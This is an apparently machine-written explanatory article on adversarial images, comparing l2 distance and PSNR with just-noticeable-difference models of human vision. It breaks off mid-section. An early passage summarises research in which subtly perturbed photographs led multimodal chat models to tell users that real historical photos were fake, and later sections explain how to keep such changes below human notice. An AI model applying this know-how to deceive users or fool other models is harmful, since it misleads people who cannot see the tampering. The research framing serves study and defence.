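# Just noticeable difference models and whether l2 distance tracks the distortion people see in adversarial images

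## Adversarial images, pixel distance and the threshold of noticing

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a computer vision model misreads it. The maker finds the pixel changes that push the model hardest toward a wrong answer and applies them. The result is supposed to look unchanged to a person, but researchers seldom test this on people. Instead, they compute a number from the pixels, very often the l2 distance, and assume that nobody will notice the changes if that number is small.

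Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the textbook example of an adversarial image in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started from a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. For every pixel value, they calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error, then moved every value by the same tiny step in the direction that did. The step matched the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, one level out of 256. According to the caption for the same pictures in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon".

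Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If each of n inputs changes by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with n even when ε stays fixed, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen in them.

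Current models have the same weakness. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered the Apollo 11 moon-landing photograph until publicly available networks that match pictures with text placed it close to the phrase "fake news", changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels out of 255. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, a model whose internals they had never seen, then labelled the photograph fake in its reply to a user. They altered seven other pictures of well-documented events in the same way and tested all eight on six models. The rate of "fake" verdicts ranged from 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview.

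### Who needs the change to be invisible

The victim of that attack is the user, who sees an ordinary photograph and has no sign that the model is answering about something else. A visible smear across the moon would reveal the attack. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) makes the more general point that if a person recognises the trick, ordinary measures can often stop the harm.

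Defenders also needed a definition of "looks the same" that a computer can evaluate, because the most successful defence by then was adversarial training, which generates altered pictures within some distance of the originals and teaches the model to give both the same label. A definition that is too narrow leaves the model open to changes that people cannot see, while one that is too wide, as Sharif and colleagues pointed out, may train the model to insist on a label that people would reject.

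Some researchers doubt that invisibility matters much. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over instead of altering it undetectably.

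Zhang and colleagues think they have found the missing case, because in their setting the harm comes from the user's ignorance. But they also concede that their alterations are "not fully imperceptible", particularly in high-resolution pictures, and add that an attacker may be content to fool only some people. This brings them closer to the earlier position of Gilmer and colleagues, who had already allowed that some attacks benefit from being harder to spot without depending on perfect concealment. On either account, the important question is how many people notice, and under what conditions, which can be measured.

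### Three distances between pictures

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between an altered image and its original. *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), writes the altered image as x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the perturbation. The attacker must keep the size of δ at or below a limit ε, called the perturbation budget.

"Size" can mean several things. The usual family of measures, the lp distances, raises the absolute value of each pixel difference to the power p, adds up the results, and takes the p-th root. Three members of the family do nearly all the work:

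- The l0 distance is the number of values that changed. (It comes from the formula only by convention, since there is no zeroth root.)
- The l2 distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences, ordinary straight-line distance with one dimension per pixel value.
- The l-infinity distance is the largest single difference.

Take a picture of four grey pixels, with values 52, 120, 200 and 90 on the scale from 0 to 255, and change it to 55, 120, 196 and 90. The perturbation is (3, 0, −4, 0). Two values changed, so l0 is 2. The l2 distance is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 0) = 5. The largest change is 4, so l-infinity is 4. Other perturbations of the same picture reach the same l2 distance by different routes:

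| Perturbation | l0 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4, 0) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (4, −2, 2, −1) | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Shuffling the numbers inside any of these brackets would leave all three distances unchanged. The original values 52, 120, 200 and 90 don't affect them either.

Colour pictures have three values per pixel, so a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Many authors rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, the largest possible l2 distance between two such thumbnails is √3,072, or about 55.4. A budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to 8 of the original levels.

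Image-processing engineers tend to quote a relative of l2. Dividing the squared l2 distance by the number of values gives the mean squared error, 25/4 = 6.25 in the example. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, compares this error with the square of the largest possible value and puts the result on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

For the four pixels, PSNR is about 40.2 decibels. A higher PSNR means the copy is closer to the original, and identical pictures have an infinite PSNR. Doubling the l2 distance lowers PSNR by about 6 decibels. For pictures of the same size, ranking a set of altered copies by PSNR therefore gives the reverse of ranking them by l2 distance.

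Using PSNR as evidence that a change is hard to see therefore means relying on l2 distance. Guo and colleagues list PSNR first among the measures of imperceptibility. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports attacks with success rates of up to 97% against GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 that keep PSNR above 30 decibels. Thirty decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels out of 255. Changing every value by exactly 4 levels would give a PSNR of 36.1 decibels, compared with 30.1 for 8 levels and 24.0 for 16.

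One practical advantage of PSNR is that it accounts for image size. An l2 distance is hard to interpret without knowing the image size. At a PSNR of 30 decibels, for example, the l2 distance on the 0-to-1 scale is about 1.75 for a 32-by-32 colour image and about 12.3 for a 224-by-224 one.

### The just noticeable difference

In the 1830s the physiologist Ernst Heinrich Weber had people compare weights by lifting them, and found that the smallest difference they could feel was a roughly constant fraction of the weight. Someone who can just tell 105 grams from 100 will need 210 to notice a difference from 200. Weber's law is written ΔI / I = k, where I is the starting intensity, ΔI is the smallest noticeable addition, and k is a constant that differs from one sense to another. The law also applies to the brightness of light, so a lamp that is obvious in a dim room makes no visible difference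 in a sunlit one. For brightness, it holds well at daylight levels and breaks down in the dark.

A person's threshold is gradual. Someone shown the same faint change twenty times will notice it on some trials and miss it on others. As the change gets larger, the share of trials on which they notice it rises along a curve from low to nearly 100%. Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow ran randomised experiments on weights in the 1880s and concluded that this curve is continuous, with no point below which differences stop affecting people's judgements.

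To get a single number from such a curve, one has to choose a height on it. Many sources use 50%. Others use 75%, which makes sense when observers must choose between two options, because guesses are right half the time and 75% is midway between that and a perfect score. The just noticeable difference, or JND, is the smallest change that an observer detects with a stated probability under stated viewing conditions.

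The choice of cut-off can matter a good deal. The user study in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) gives three points on such a curve. Volunteers saw photographs of faces paired with altered copies, 30 pairs at each budget, and had to identify the altered one. They succeeded 35% of the time at a budget of 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Straight lines drawn between those points put the 50% threshold at a budget of about 6/255 and the 75% threshold at about 12/255, twice as large, from the same answers by the same people. (The 35% is lower than blind guessing would yield if the volunteers had been forced to pick one of two, so they could probably also answer that they saw no difference. In that case 50% is the more natural cut-off.)

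The "stated viewing conditions" also matter, most obviously whether the observer can compare the picture with the original. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed people 50 pictures in random order, half of them altered, and asked them to label each one "perturbed" or "clean" without seeing the original. Participants caught 27.4% of the altered pictures at a budget of 8/255 and 42% at 16/255, less than half the rates in the face study at the same budgets. The two studies used different attacks and photographs, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the missing original, but it is in the expected direction.

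Caution may also explain some of the misses. At the larger budget, participants mislabelled only 2% of the clean pictures, so when they called a picture perturbed they were right about 95% of the time. Less cautious observers would have caught more of the altered pictures but raised more false alarms. A detection rate depends on how willing people are to say "yes" as well as on what they can see, and these participants knew they were looking for tampering, unlike someone scrolling through a news feed. Gilmer and colleagues made the related point that what counts as indistinguishable depends partly on how much time people have and whether they have any reason to look for differences.

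Whether people see pixel-level noise also depends on the screen and how far away they sit. A pixel a quarter of a millimetre wide covers about 1.4 minutes of arc at 60 centimetres. At 120 centimetres it covers half that, which is below the finest detail that normal eyesight resolves (about one minute). Pixel-level grain therefore blends into flat grey as the viewer moves back, and reappears when the image is enlarged. Sharif and colleagues showed each of their thumbnails at its original size and enlarged two and four times.

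### What people mean by "imperceptible"

The JND concerns whether an observer can tell that anything has changed. Authors who call a perturbation imperceptible sometimes mean that an observer cannot detect it, and Gilmer and colleagues call such a perturbation indistinguishable.

Sometimes they mean that a viewer may well see a difference but will think it minor, such as a little grain in the sky or a blotch that could pass for poor compression. The nearest category in Gilmer and colleagues' scheme is the "non-suspicious" input, which is any input a person would accept as real, whether or not it was made from another picture. Attackers are not reliable judges of this. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on people, drew on more than 30,000 crowd-sourced ratings of "unrestricted" attacks, which don't have the usual cap on pixel distance. The raters easily told these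 images from authentic pictures, though earlier papers had described such images as imperceptible.

Sometimes the claim is only that the object still looks like the same kind of thing, as when a noisy picture of a panda is still recognizable as a panda. Gilmer and colleagues call this content preservation and give the example of a pirate restreaming a pay-per-view boxing match. The pirate can crop the video or re-film it off a television, and the audience will tolerate the changes because they want to watch the fight. Zhang and colleagues relied on something similar when they altered photographs of medicine boxes. Models read printed text well, so the attack needed a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one. It could still succeed if a viewer noticed the noise, as long as the viewer recognized the medicine and did not question the image further.

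A change that nobody can detect will also look minor and leave the object recognisable. But a change can look minor or leave the object recognisable and still be visible, so showing that people recognise the panda doesn't show that they missed the noise. Sharif and colleagues, for instance, asked separate groups of people to name what the original and altered pictures showed, which tests recognition but not detection.

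Guo and colleagues describe the standard practice as confining perturbations to a range ε "to ensure they remain visually imperceptible", usually by limiting an lp distance. The l2 distance does not depend on the screen, the viewer, the viewing time or where in the image the changes fall. Engineers who model vision instead estimate a separate threshold for each pixel, in a just noticeable difference (JND) map. Does l2 distance still track the chance that someone detects a change, how bad a noticed change looks, or the point at which the subject of the image is no longer recognizable?

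## How a visibility threshold is estimated for each pixel

Image compressors have to discard information, which does no harm if people don't notice the resulting errors. Chou and Li (1995), in *A perceptually tuned subband image coder*, therefore calculated visibility thresholds from the image itself and designed their compressor to keep its errors below them. Their model accounts for two effects, which most later pixel-based models also include. The first is luminance adaptation, which means that the visibility threshold depends on the brightness of the background. The second is contrast masking, which means that the threshold rises where the surroundings vary strongly.

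### The brightness of the background

For luminance adaptation, the model first averages the brightness of a small patch around the pixel. Call this average B, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The threshold T_L, in grey levels, is then:

T_L = 17 · (1 − √(B / 127)) + 3, for B up to 127

T_L = (3 / 128) · (B − 127) + 3, for B above 127

This gives a threshold of 20 levels on black, 3 on mid-grey and 6 on white. A change of 5 levels should therefore be visible on mid-grey but not on black or white. The threshold varies most at the dark end, falling to 11.5 at grey level 32 and 7.9 at grey level 64.

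Weber's law, which would put the lowest threshold on black, fails in the dark. Grey levels also aren't proportional to light. On a screen that follows the common sRGB standard, a pixel at level 20 out of 255 gives off only about 0.7% as much light as a white one, and light reflected from the room makes it even harder to tell from black.

Wu, Shi and Lin (2012), in *A Survey of Visual Just Noticeable Difference Estimation*, illustrate the threshold in dark regions with a black square whose central region they brighten in steps. From a distance of four times the image height, viewers notice nothing at level 5 and can hardly see the region at level 15 even when they stare at it, but most see it easily at level 30, which is consistent with a threshold of 20.

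It is worth checking any copy of the formula against the values of 20, 3 and 6, because several reprints omit the "+3" from the dark branch. The survey omits it, as do *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Pattern Complexity* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2017) and *Active Image Indexing* (2022), which describes a system that alters pictures imperceptibly to make copies easier to find. Without the "+3", the threshold falls from 17 on black to about 0.07 at level 126, then jumps to 3 at level 127. This can't be right, because a change of one level would be visible on one grey and invisible on the next.

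*Unified Spatial Masking for Just-Noticeable Difference Estimation* by Wu, Qi and Shi (2013) has the correct version. It gives the dark branch as 20 − 17 · √(B / 127), which is the formula with the "+3", rearranged. *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages* (2024), which describes a way to hide messages in parts of a picture, also keeps the "+3".

### The contrast of the surroundings

The luminance curve applies to flat backgrounds, but photographs are mostly not flat. A faint mark that stands out on a blank wall may disappear on a patterned one, so the model measures how sharply brightness changes around each pixel.

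The model measures luminance contrast at each pixel with four filters, each a 5 by 5 grid of weights centred on the pixel. One filter has the weights 1, 3, 8, 3, 1 in the row above the pixel, the same weights with minus signs in the row below, and zeros everywhere else. The model multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel under it, adds the products and divides by 16, which is the sum of the weights in the row above. The result is a weighted average of the row above minus a weighted average of the row below. The other three filters make the same comparison from left to right and along the two diagonals. The largest of the four results, ignoring signs, is the luminance contrast, C.

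On a clean horizontal edge between a dark area at level 27 and a bright one at level 227, C is 200. In a flat area it is 0. The masking threshold is then roughly proportional:

T_C = 0.115 · C

According to the survey by Wu and colleagues, the 0.115 comes from experiments that measured how large a change had to be before people saw it at different luminance contrasts. Modellers then fitted a straight line to the results.

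A straight line keeps climbing, however, and people's thresholds level off. Wu and colleagues put the limit of the straight line at a contrast of about 80, citing work that Netravali and Prasada published in 1977. In *Pattern Masking Estimation in Image with Structural Uncertainty*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2013) replaced the line with a curve fitted to measured thresholds:

T_C = 0.115 · 16 · C^2.4 / (C² + 26²)

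When C is much larger than 26, the fraction is close to C^0.4, so doubling the contrast raises the threshold by only about a third. When C is small, the threshold grows faster than the contrast does. The two versions give these thresholds, in grey levels:

| Luminance contrast | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 80 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| 200 | 23.0 | 15.1 |
| 255 | 29.3 | 16.7 |

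They nearly agree at 80. For an edge between pure black and pure white, the curve allows over 40% less change.

### Combining the two thresholds

Each pixel now has two thresholds, but the model uses only one. Chou and Li take the larger, which amounts to assuming that only the stronger effect hides distortion.

Yang, Lin and colleagues proposed a different rule in the early 2000s, which they called the nonlinear additivity model for masking. They assume that both effects contribute but overlap, so they add the two thresholds and subtract a share, c, of the smaller:

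T = T_L + T_C − c · min(T_L, T_C)

Most accounts set c to 0.3. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2013) use this value in *Just Noticeable Difference Estimation For Images with Free-Energy Principle* and credit it to Yang's group. The 2012 survey gives 0.25, although it shares three authors with the free-energy paper. With c at 0.3, the rule gives the larger threshold plus 70% of the smaller, so its result is never lower than that of Chou and Li's rule for the same two thresholds.

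Three pixels show how the rules differ. The first is in a flat mid-grey area with an average brightness of 127. The second is on a faint boundary between levels 12 and 52, in a dark area with an average brightness of 32. The third is on a strong edge between levels 27 and 227, where the average brightness is also 127. The masking thresholds come from the straight line.

| Pixel | T_L | T_C | Larger of the two | Sum less 0.3 of the smaller |
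|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mid-grey | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dark, slightly uneven | 11.5 | 4.6 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| Strong edge | 3.0 | 23.0 | 23.0 | 25.1 |

The dispute over c hardly matters here, since a value of 0.25 would raise the dark pixel's threshold only from 14.7 to 14.9. The choice of rule matters more, and its effect is greatest where the two thresholds are equal. There, Yang's rule gives 1.7 times Chou and Li's value.

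### Too much for edges, too little for texture

The thresholds in the last row of the table are doubtful. If the edge is the outline of a dark roof against a bright sky, both rules imply that pixels along it could become more than 20 levels brighter or darker without anyone noticing. In reality the outline would look ragged, and people are very sensitive to breaks in a clean outline. Wu and colleagues added noise to a well-known test photograph of a cameraman in proportion to each model's thresholds, and judged that both Chou and Li's model and Yang's put too much noise on the man's clothing.

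For texture, the formula errs in the other direction, toward thresholds that are too low. A clean edge between levels 97 and 157 has a contrast of 60, which gives a masking threshold of 6.9. In gravel whose pixels switch between the same two levels in no particular order, each filter averages light and dark pixels on both sides before it compares the sides. Much of the variation cancels out, so the contrast is usually well below 60 and can't exceed it. The model therefore tends to give the gravel a lower threshold than the edge, although a stray light pixel is much harder to notice in gravel.

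Measurements suggest that the shortfall is large. In the pattern-masking study, Wu and colleagues measured people's visibility thresholds for nine pictures of texture. Six of the pictures had average thresholds between 28.6 and 33.6 grey levels. Using the straight line, Chou and Li's rule can produce a threshold of at most 29.3, and only at an edge between pure black and pure white.

Both errors arise because C measures how much brightness changes but not whether the change is orderly. The survey by Wu and colleagues illustrates this with two synthetic pictures, one of regular diagonal bars and one of random noise. The formula predicts more masking for the bars because they have higher contrast, but the random noise hides far more from human viewers.

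Yang's group tried to correct the masking threshold at edges with the Canny edge detector, a standard algorithm that traces steep changes in brightness as thin lines. Where it detects an edge, their model multiplies the masking threshold by a small weight before combining it with the luminance threshold. A weight of 0.1, for example, would lower the masking threshold on the strong edge from 23 to 2.3 and the combined threshold from 25.1 to 4.6.

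Lowering the threshold on edges is only a partial remedy. The result depends on what the detector classifies as an edge, and Wu and colleagues report that the method protects the main outlines while noise still damages secondary ones. It also does not raise the threshold in textured areas.

Viewers' preferences also suggest that Yang's model estimates too little masking in textured areas. In the free-energy study, Wu and colleagues compared it with their own model, which moves more of the noise into disordered areas. Sixteen people looked at pairs of noisy pictures with equal total noise and scored the difference in quality from 0 (same) to 3 (much better). They preferred the new model's version by an average of 1 point for a picture of a port with open water and 0.69 for a picture of a tank on grass. They preferred Yang's by a quarter of a point for two pictures with prominent faces, where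 the new model had treated slight noise in the originals as disorder. To improve the estimate for texture, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2010), in *Just noticeable difference for images with decomposition model*, split the picture into a structural and a textural image and estimated masking separately in each.

### Thresholds for wave patterns

A second family of models sets thresholds for patterns instead of pixels. These models divide the image into small blocks and represent each block as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad gradients to fine stripes. They give each pattern a threshold, then adjust it for brightness and contrast.

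The starting thresholds come from the contrast sensitivity function, which describes how well people see patterns of different fineness. Fineness is measured in cycles per degree, the number of light-dark pairs in one degree of the viewer's field of view. People are most sensitive to moderately coarse patterns and much less so to very fine ones. One version in the survey by Wu and colleagues gives the threshold at w cycles per degree as e^(0.18w) / (1.33 + 0.11w), before further scaling.

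Block-based models account for viewing distance, which Chou and Li's formula leaves out. On a screen with pixels a quarter of a millimetre across, stripes one pixel wide come to about 21 cycles per degree from 60 centimetres away and about 42 from 120 centimetres. By the survey's formula, the threshold for seeing them rises roughly 27-fold when the viewer moves back, while Chou and Li's thresholds stay the same. But block-based models treat each block separately from its neighbours, so they can misjudge masking, especially in complicated texture.

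### What a JND map asserts

Running a pixel-based model at every pixel produces a JND map, a grid of thresholds the same size as the picture. An entry of 12 means the model estimates that the pixel could become up to 12 levels lighter or darker without anyone noticing.

A just noticeable difference model uses only the original picture to estimate how much each pixel can change before a viewer notices. The resulting map doesn't depend on what change someone later makes. A visible-difference predictor also needs the altered copy, and it estimates the probability that a viewer will detect a difference between the two pictures at each point. *Towards Top-Down Just Noticeable Difference Estimation of Natural Images* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) sets out this distinction formally.

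*ColorVideoVDP* by Mantiuk, Hanji and colleagues (2024) is a recent relative of these predictors. It converts both pictures into the light that a specified screen would give off, including reflections from the room, and uses the viewing distance to work out how many pixels fit into a degree of visual angle. It then separates brightness from colour and coarse patterns from fine ones, and applies contrast sensitivity and masking to the differences in each band. Finally, it combines those differences into a single quality score and produces a map of where they lie. These extra steps let it account for how a perturbation is arranged, which a JND map can't do because it is calculated without the perturbation.

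Chou and Li's formula doesn't specify what share of viewers would detect a change at the threshold. Wu and colleagues describe the threshold as a level below which most viewers, for example 75%, can't detect the change. With that figure, up to 25% of viewers may still see a change below the threshold, which is a stricter limit than the usual cut-offs of 50% and 75% detection.

Researchers usually test a threshold map by randomly adding or subtracting the threshold at each pixel of the picture. *A Perceptual Distinguishability Predictor For JND-Noise-Contaminated Images* describes the common check of whether people can tell the noisy picture from the original. When researchers compare two models, they often rescale the noise first so that both noisy pictures have the same mean squared error, and ask which looks better. This second test shows whether a map puts noise in the right places, but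 it can't confirm the thresholds themselves, because doubling every threshold would produce the same noisy picture after rescaling.

The survey by Wu and colleagues illustrates how much the placement of noise matters with an example. They added evenly spread noise to one copy of a small picture and map-guided noise to another. Both copies have a PSNR of 26.84 decibels, or a root-mean-square change of about 11.6 levels, so they are equally far from the original in l2 distance. The evenly spread noise is easy to see, but Wu and colleagues describe the map-guided noise as almost invisible. They give no detection rates.

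### Why changes below every threshold can still be visible

By the map's own figures, a picture can look different even when every pixel stays within its threshold. For example, the threshold in a flat mid-grey area is 3 levels. Raising every pixel in the left half by 2 levels and lowering every pixel in the right half by 2 keeps each pixel within that threshold, but creates a step of 4 levels down the middle. This is more than the 3 levels that the luminance curve gives as the smallest visible difference on mid-grey.

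Scattering the same +2 and −2 changes at random affects neither the l2 distance nor the size of each pixel's change relative to its threshold. But from far enough away, a viewer can see the step but not the random grain.

Experiments with striped patterns repeatedly show that people can detect a fainter pattern when it covers a larger area. *Area summation in human vision at and above detection threshold* discusses two explanations. In the first, the visual system adds weak signals from many small detectors across the area into a stronger one. The second is probability summation, in which the detectors work separately and a larger pattern gives more of them a chance to respond. If a viewer has a 2% chance of noticing a change in each of 50 separate places, the chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

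Under probability summation, the threshold for k equally visible patches is the threshold for one patch multiplied by k^(−1/β), where β measures how steeply detection rises as the pattern gets stronger. *Contextual Interactions in Grating Plaid Configurations Are Explained by Natural Image Statistics* takes β to be between 3.5 and 4. The predicted threshold for four patches is then 0.67 to 0.71 times the threshold for one.

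Compression engineers have had to allow for the same effect, because a compressor leaves errors all over the picture. Ahumada and Watson, in a model that sets thresholds for wave patterns in blocks, recommend dividing the single-block threshold by the fourth root of the number of blocks that contribute to detection. For a region of 16 by 16 blocks the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the threshold falls to a quarter. If people needed a change of 3 levels to see a pattern in one block, they would see it across all 256 at 0.75 of a level, which is finer than an ordinary 8-bit file can record. (The rule applies to blocks. Neighbouring pixels are too closely linked for anyone to apply it to the number of pixels.)

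Jiang and colleagues avoid part of the problem by starting from the whole picture. They break it into components, from broad structure to fine detail, and rebuild it from more and more of them. In experiments with 500 images, they determined the point at which the rebuilt copy looked the same as the original. Their model predicts this point for a new picture, and the difference between the original and the rebuilt copy becomes the JND map. People see all the changes at once when they compare the two, so their judgement already reflects any summing across the picture. But it applies only to the loss of some fine detail. Making every change positive while keeping its size would produce a different picture, brighter in patches, which the experiments did not test.

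## Liu et al.'s separate treatment of edges and texture

Chou and Li's formula tends to allow more change on a clean edge than in gravel, although gravel hides changes better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that the formula does not distinguish edge masking, the part of contrast masking due to clean outlines, from texture masking, the part due to busy detail. Their model therefore splits the picture into two layers before measuring any contrast, then estimates edge masking from one layer and texture masking from the other.

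Liu, Lin and colleagues had presented the idea two months earlier in a conference paper, *Enhanced Just Noticeable Difference (JND) estimation with image decomposition* (2010), mainly as a way to stop models from setting thresholds too low in texture.

### Why an edge hides less

The model relies on entropy masking, a property of human vision that makes changes harder to see where an image is less predictable. Entropy measures how hard something is to predict. A few misplaced pixels stand out on a roofline because people can predict how the line continues, but a misplaced pebble in a gravel path goes unnoticed because they can't predict where each pebble should be. In the free-energy study, Wu and colleagues give similar examples, noting that people easily see any change to a straight line on a plain background but don't take in the shape of each blade of grass in a lawn.

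Predictability and contrast can vary independently. For example, a chessboard has close to the maximum contrast a picture can have, but anyone who has seen two rows can predict the rest.

A scene's predictability also depends partly on what the viewer already knows. Wu and colleagues suggest in their survey that memory makes people more sensitive to changes in very familiar things, such as faces. A model that uses only neighbouring pixels doesn't account for this.

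### Splitting the picture into two layers

The model splits a picture f into two images that add up to it, f = u + v. The structural image, u, holds smooth regions with sharp edges, and the textural image, v, holds the remaining fine detail. Because v is whatever u leaves out, any u satisfies the equation. *Cartoon-texture evolution for two-region image segmentation* (2022) describes the split as a problem with many solutions, so an algorithm needs a rule for picking one.

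Liu and colleagues base theirs on total variation, which measures how much brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. For a single row, it is the sum of the absolute differences between each pixel and the next. For a whole picture, it is the sum over all pixels of √(a² + b²), where a and b are the differences in brightness between a pixel and its neighbours to the right and below.

*Segmentation of Scanning Tunneling Microscopy Images Using Variational Methods and Empirical Wavelets* (2018) traces this kind of split to a method that Rudin, Osher and Fatemi published in 1992. Their method chooses the u that makes the following sum as small as possible:

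TV(u) + λ · Σ (f − u)²

The first term is the total variation of the structural image u, which is low when the image has few steps. The second is the squared l2 distance between u and the original image, which grows as more detail is removed from u. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Later variants measure the leftover detail differently, but the classic version is the easiest to work through.

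A row of 16 pixels with eight at grey level 97 followed by eight at 157 contains a clean edge. It has one step of 60 levels, giving a total variation of 60. A row of the same length that alternates between those two levels has fifteen such steps, so its total variation is 900.

If λ is 0.01, replacing each row with flat grey at its average, 127, moves every pixel by 30 levels and makes the second term 0.01 · 16 · 30² = 144 for both rows. For the alternating row, this lowers the sum of the two terms, because it removes 900 of total variation. Flat grey is the best possible u for that row, so all of the alternation ends up in the textural image. For the edge, flat grey would raise the sum, because it would add 144 and remove only 60 of total variation.

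The best u for the edge keeps the step but makes it smaller. Moving both sides toward the middle by 6.25 levels reduces the step from 60 levels to 47.5 and gives a total of 53.75, compared with 60 for leaving the row unchanged. The other 12.5 levels of the step go into the textural image. This amount shrinks as the plain areas on either side get wider. With 50 pixels on each side instead of eight, the structural image keeps 58 of the 60 levels.

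### From two layers to one threshold

The model then measures luminance contrast in each layer separately. Write C_u for the contrast in the structural image and C_v for the contrast in the textural image. With a weight for each kind of masking, the masking threshold is:

T_C = 0.115 · (w_e · C_u + w_t · C_v)

Liu et al. divide masking into edge masking and texture masking. According to Wu and colleagues' pattern-masking study, the texture weight, w_t, is larger than the edge weight, w_e. The model then combines the masking threshold with the luminance threshold using Yang's rule.

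Two patches with equal contrast show the effect. One is a clean edge between wide plain areas at levels 97 and 157, and the other is a set of stripes two pixels wide at the same levels. One-pixel stripes would not work because the filters compare the pixels on either side of the centre, which would be equal. Both patches have a contrast of 60 in the original picture and an average brightness of about 127, so the luminance threshold is 3 for each. C_u is 58 and C_v is 2 for the edge, while C_u is 0 and C_v is 60 for the stripes.

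The table uses w_e = 1 and three values of w_t, all only for illustration. The thresholds are in grey levels and include the luminance threshold.

| Texture weight relative to edge weight | Clean edge | Stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no distinction) | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 15.9 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 29.7 |

With these weights the edge's threshold hardly changes, even though the aim is partly to protect edges. The protection comes from the ratio between the texture and edge thresholds. Suppose an engineer spreads noise with a root-mean-square size of 10 levels over equal numbers of edge and stripe pixels, in proportion to their thresholds. If the model treats edges and texture alike, both kinds of pixel get 10 levels. With a texture weight of 2, the edge pixels get about 7.1 and the stripe pixels about 12.2, but the l2 distance from the original is the same.

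The structural and textural layers overlap at every pixel, so the method doesn't sort pixels into edges and textures, although later accounts often describe it that way. Where the edge of a shadow crosses a brick wall, for example, the shadow's outline belongs mostly to the structural image and the grain of the brick to the textural one, so a pixel there gets some masking from both. Yang's edge detector would classify the same pixel as either edge or non-edge.

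### What Liu and colleagues did with it

In the letter, Liu and colleagues use the model for noise shaping, the usual test with noise in proportion to the thresholds. They also use it as a distortion gauge, to judge how bad an altered copy looks. They report favourable results for both uses on a range of images. For the conference version, they also ran a viewing test and concluded from it that their thresholds were more accurate.

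Anmin Liu, the lead author, also worked on the model in a doctoral thesis, *Visual signal coding and quality evaluation* (2012). Liu starts from the observation that PSNR doesn't always agree with human judgement, and uses JND thresholds to compress images without visible loss. To measure distortion, Liu instead proposes comparing how brightness rises and falls across edges in the original and the altered copy, which accounts for both masking and people's sensitivity to structure.

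### Stripes, fences and lettering

The stripes in the example above are a problem for the model because they are perfectly regular. A viewer can predict them as easily as the edge, so under entropy masking they should hide very little. The model still gives them the higher threshold, because total variation depends on the number and size of the steps, not on whether they form a pattern.

This was Wu and colleagues' main objection. In the free-energy study, they tested it on a synthetic picture with plain areas, black and white rings, zebra stripes and blocks of random texture. They added noise in proportion to each model's thresholds, with a mean squared error of 160. Liu's model treated the grids, zebra stripes and random blocks all as texture, so all three received heavy noise, and the damage to the zebra stripes was obvious.

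Photographs show the same fault. In the pattern-masking study, Wu and colleagues used a picture of a cemetery with steel bars and a black board with white lettering. Liu's model correctly treated the bars as edges and kept noise away from them, but it treated the lettering as texture and covered it in noise. It also set the thresholds too low for the grass and rough brick, which can hide a lot of noise. In Wu and colleagues' pattern-complexity study, the model protected most of the outlines of a building but put too much noise into the fence in front of it.

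Total variation suggests why lettering ends up partly in the textural image. One example is a long white stroke at level 227 on a wide black area at level 27, again with λ at 0.01. Darkening the stroke reduces the steps on both of its sides, and a thinner stroke has fewer pixels to change. The best structural image therefore takes 100/w levels off a stroke w pixels wide. A stroke 20 pixels wide loses only 5 of its 200 levels above the background, but a stroke one pixel wide loses 100. The levels removed go into the textural image, where the larger weight applies.

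Because text is important on computer screens, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2016) developed a separate model for screen images in *Just Noticeable Difference Estimation for Screen Content Images*. They describe each edge by its brightness, contrast and structure, and estimate visibility differently for each. This describes edges more closely than a single edge weight does.

### What counts as texture

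Wu and colleagues note in their survey that texture has no rigorous definition, which makes it hard to separate from everything else. *Cartoon-texture evolution for two-region image segmentation* gives a mathematical reason for the difficulty, which is that properties shared by all types of texture are hard to find.

Scale is a large part of the problem. *Segmentation of Scanning Tunneling Microscopy Images Using Variational Methods and Empirical Wavelets* notes that the same feature can be texture at one scale and structure at another. With λ still at 0.01, long rows of stripes at levels 97 and 157 divide between the layers like this:

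| Stripe width in pixels | Contrast left in the structural image | Contrast in the textural image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 10 | 50 |
| 8 | 35 | 25 |
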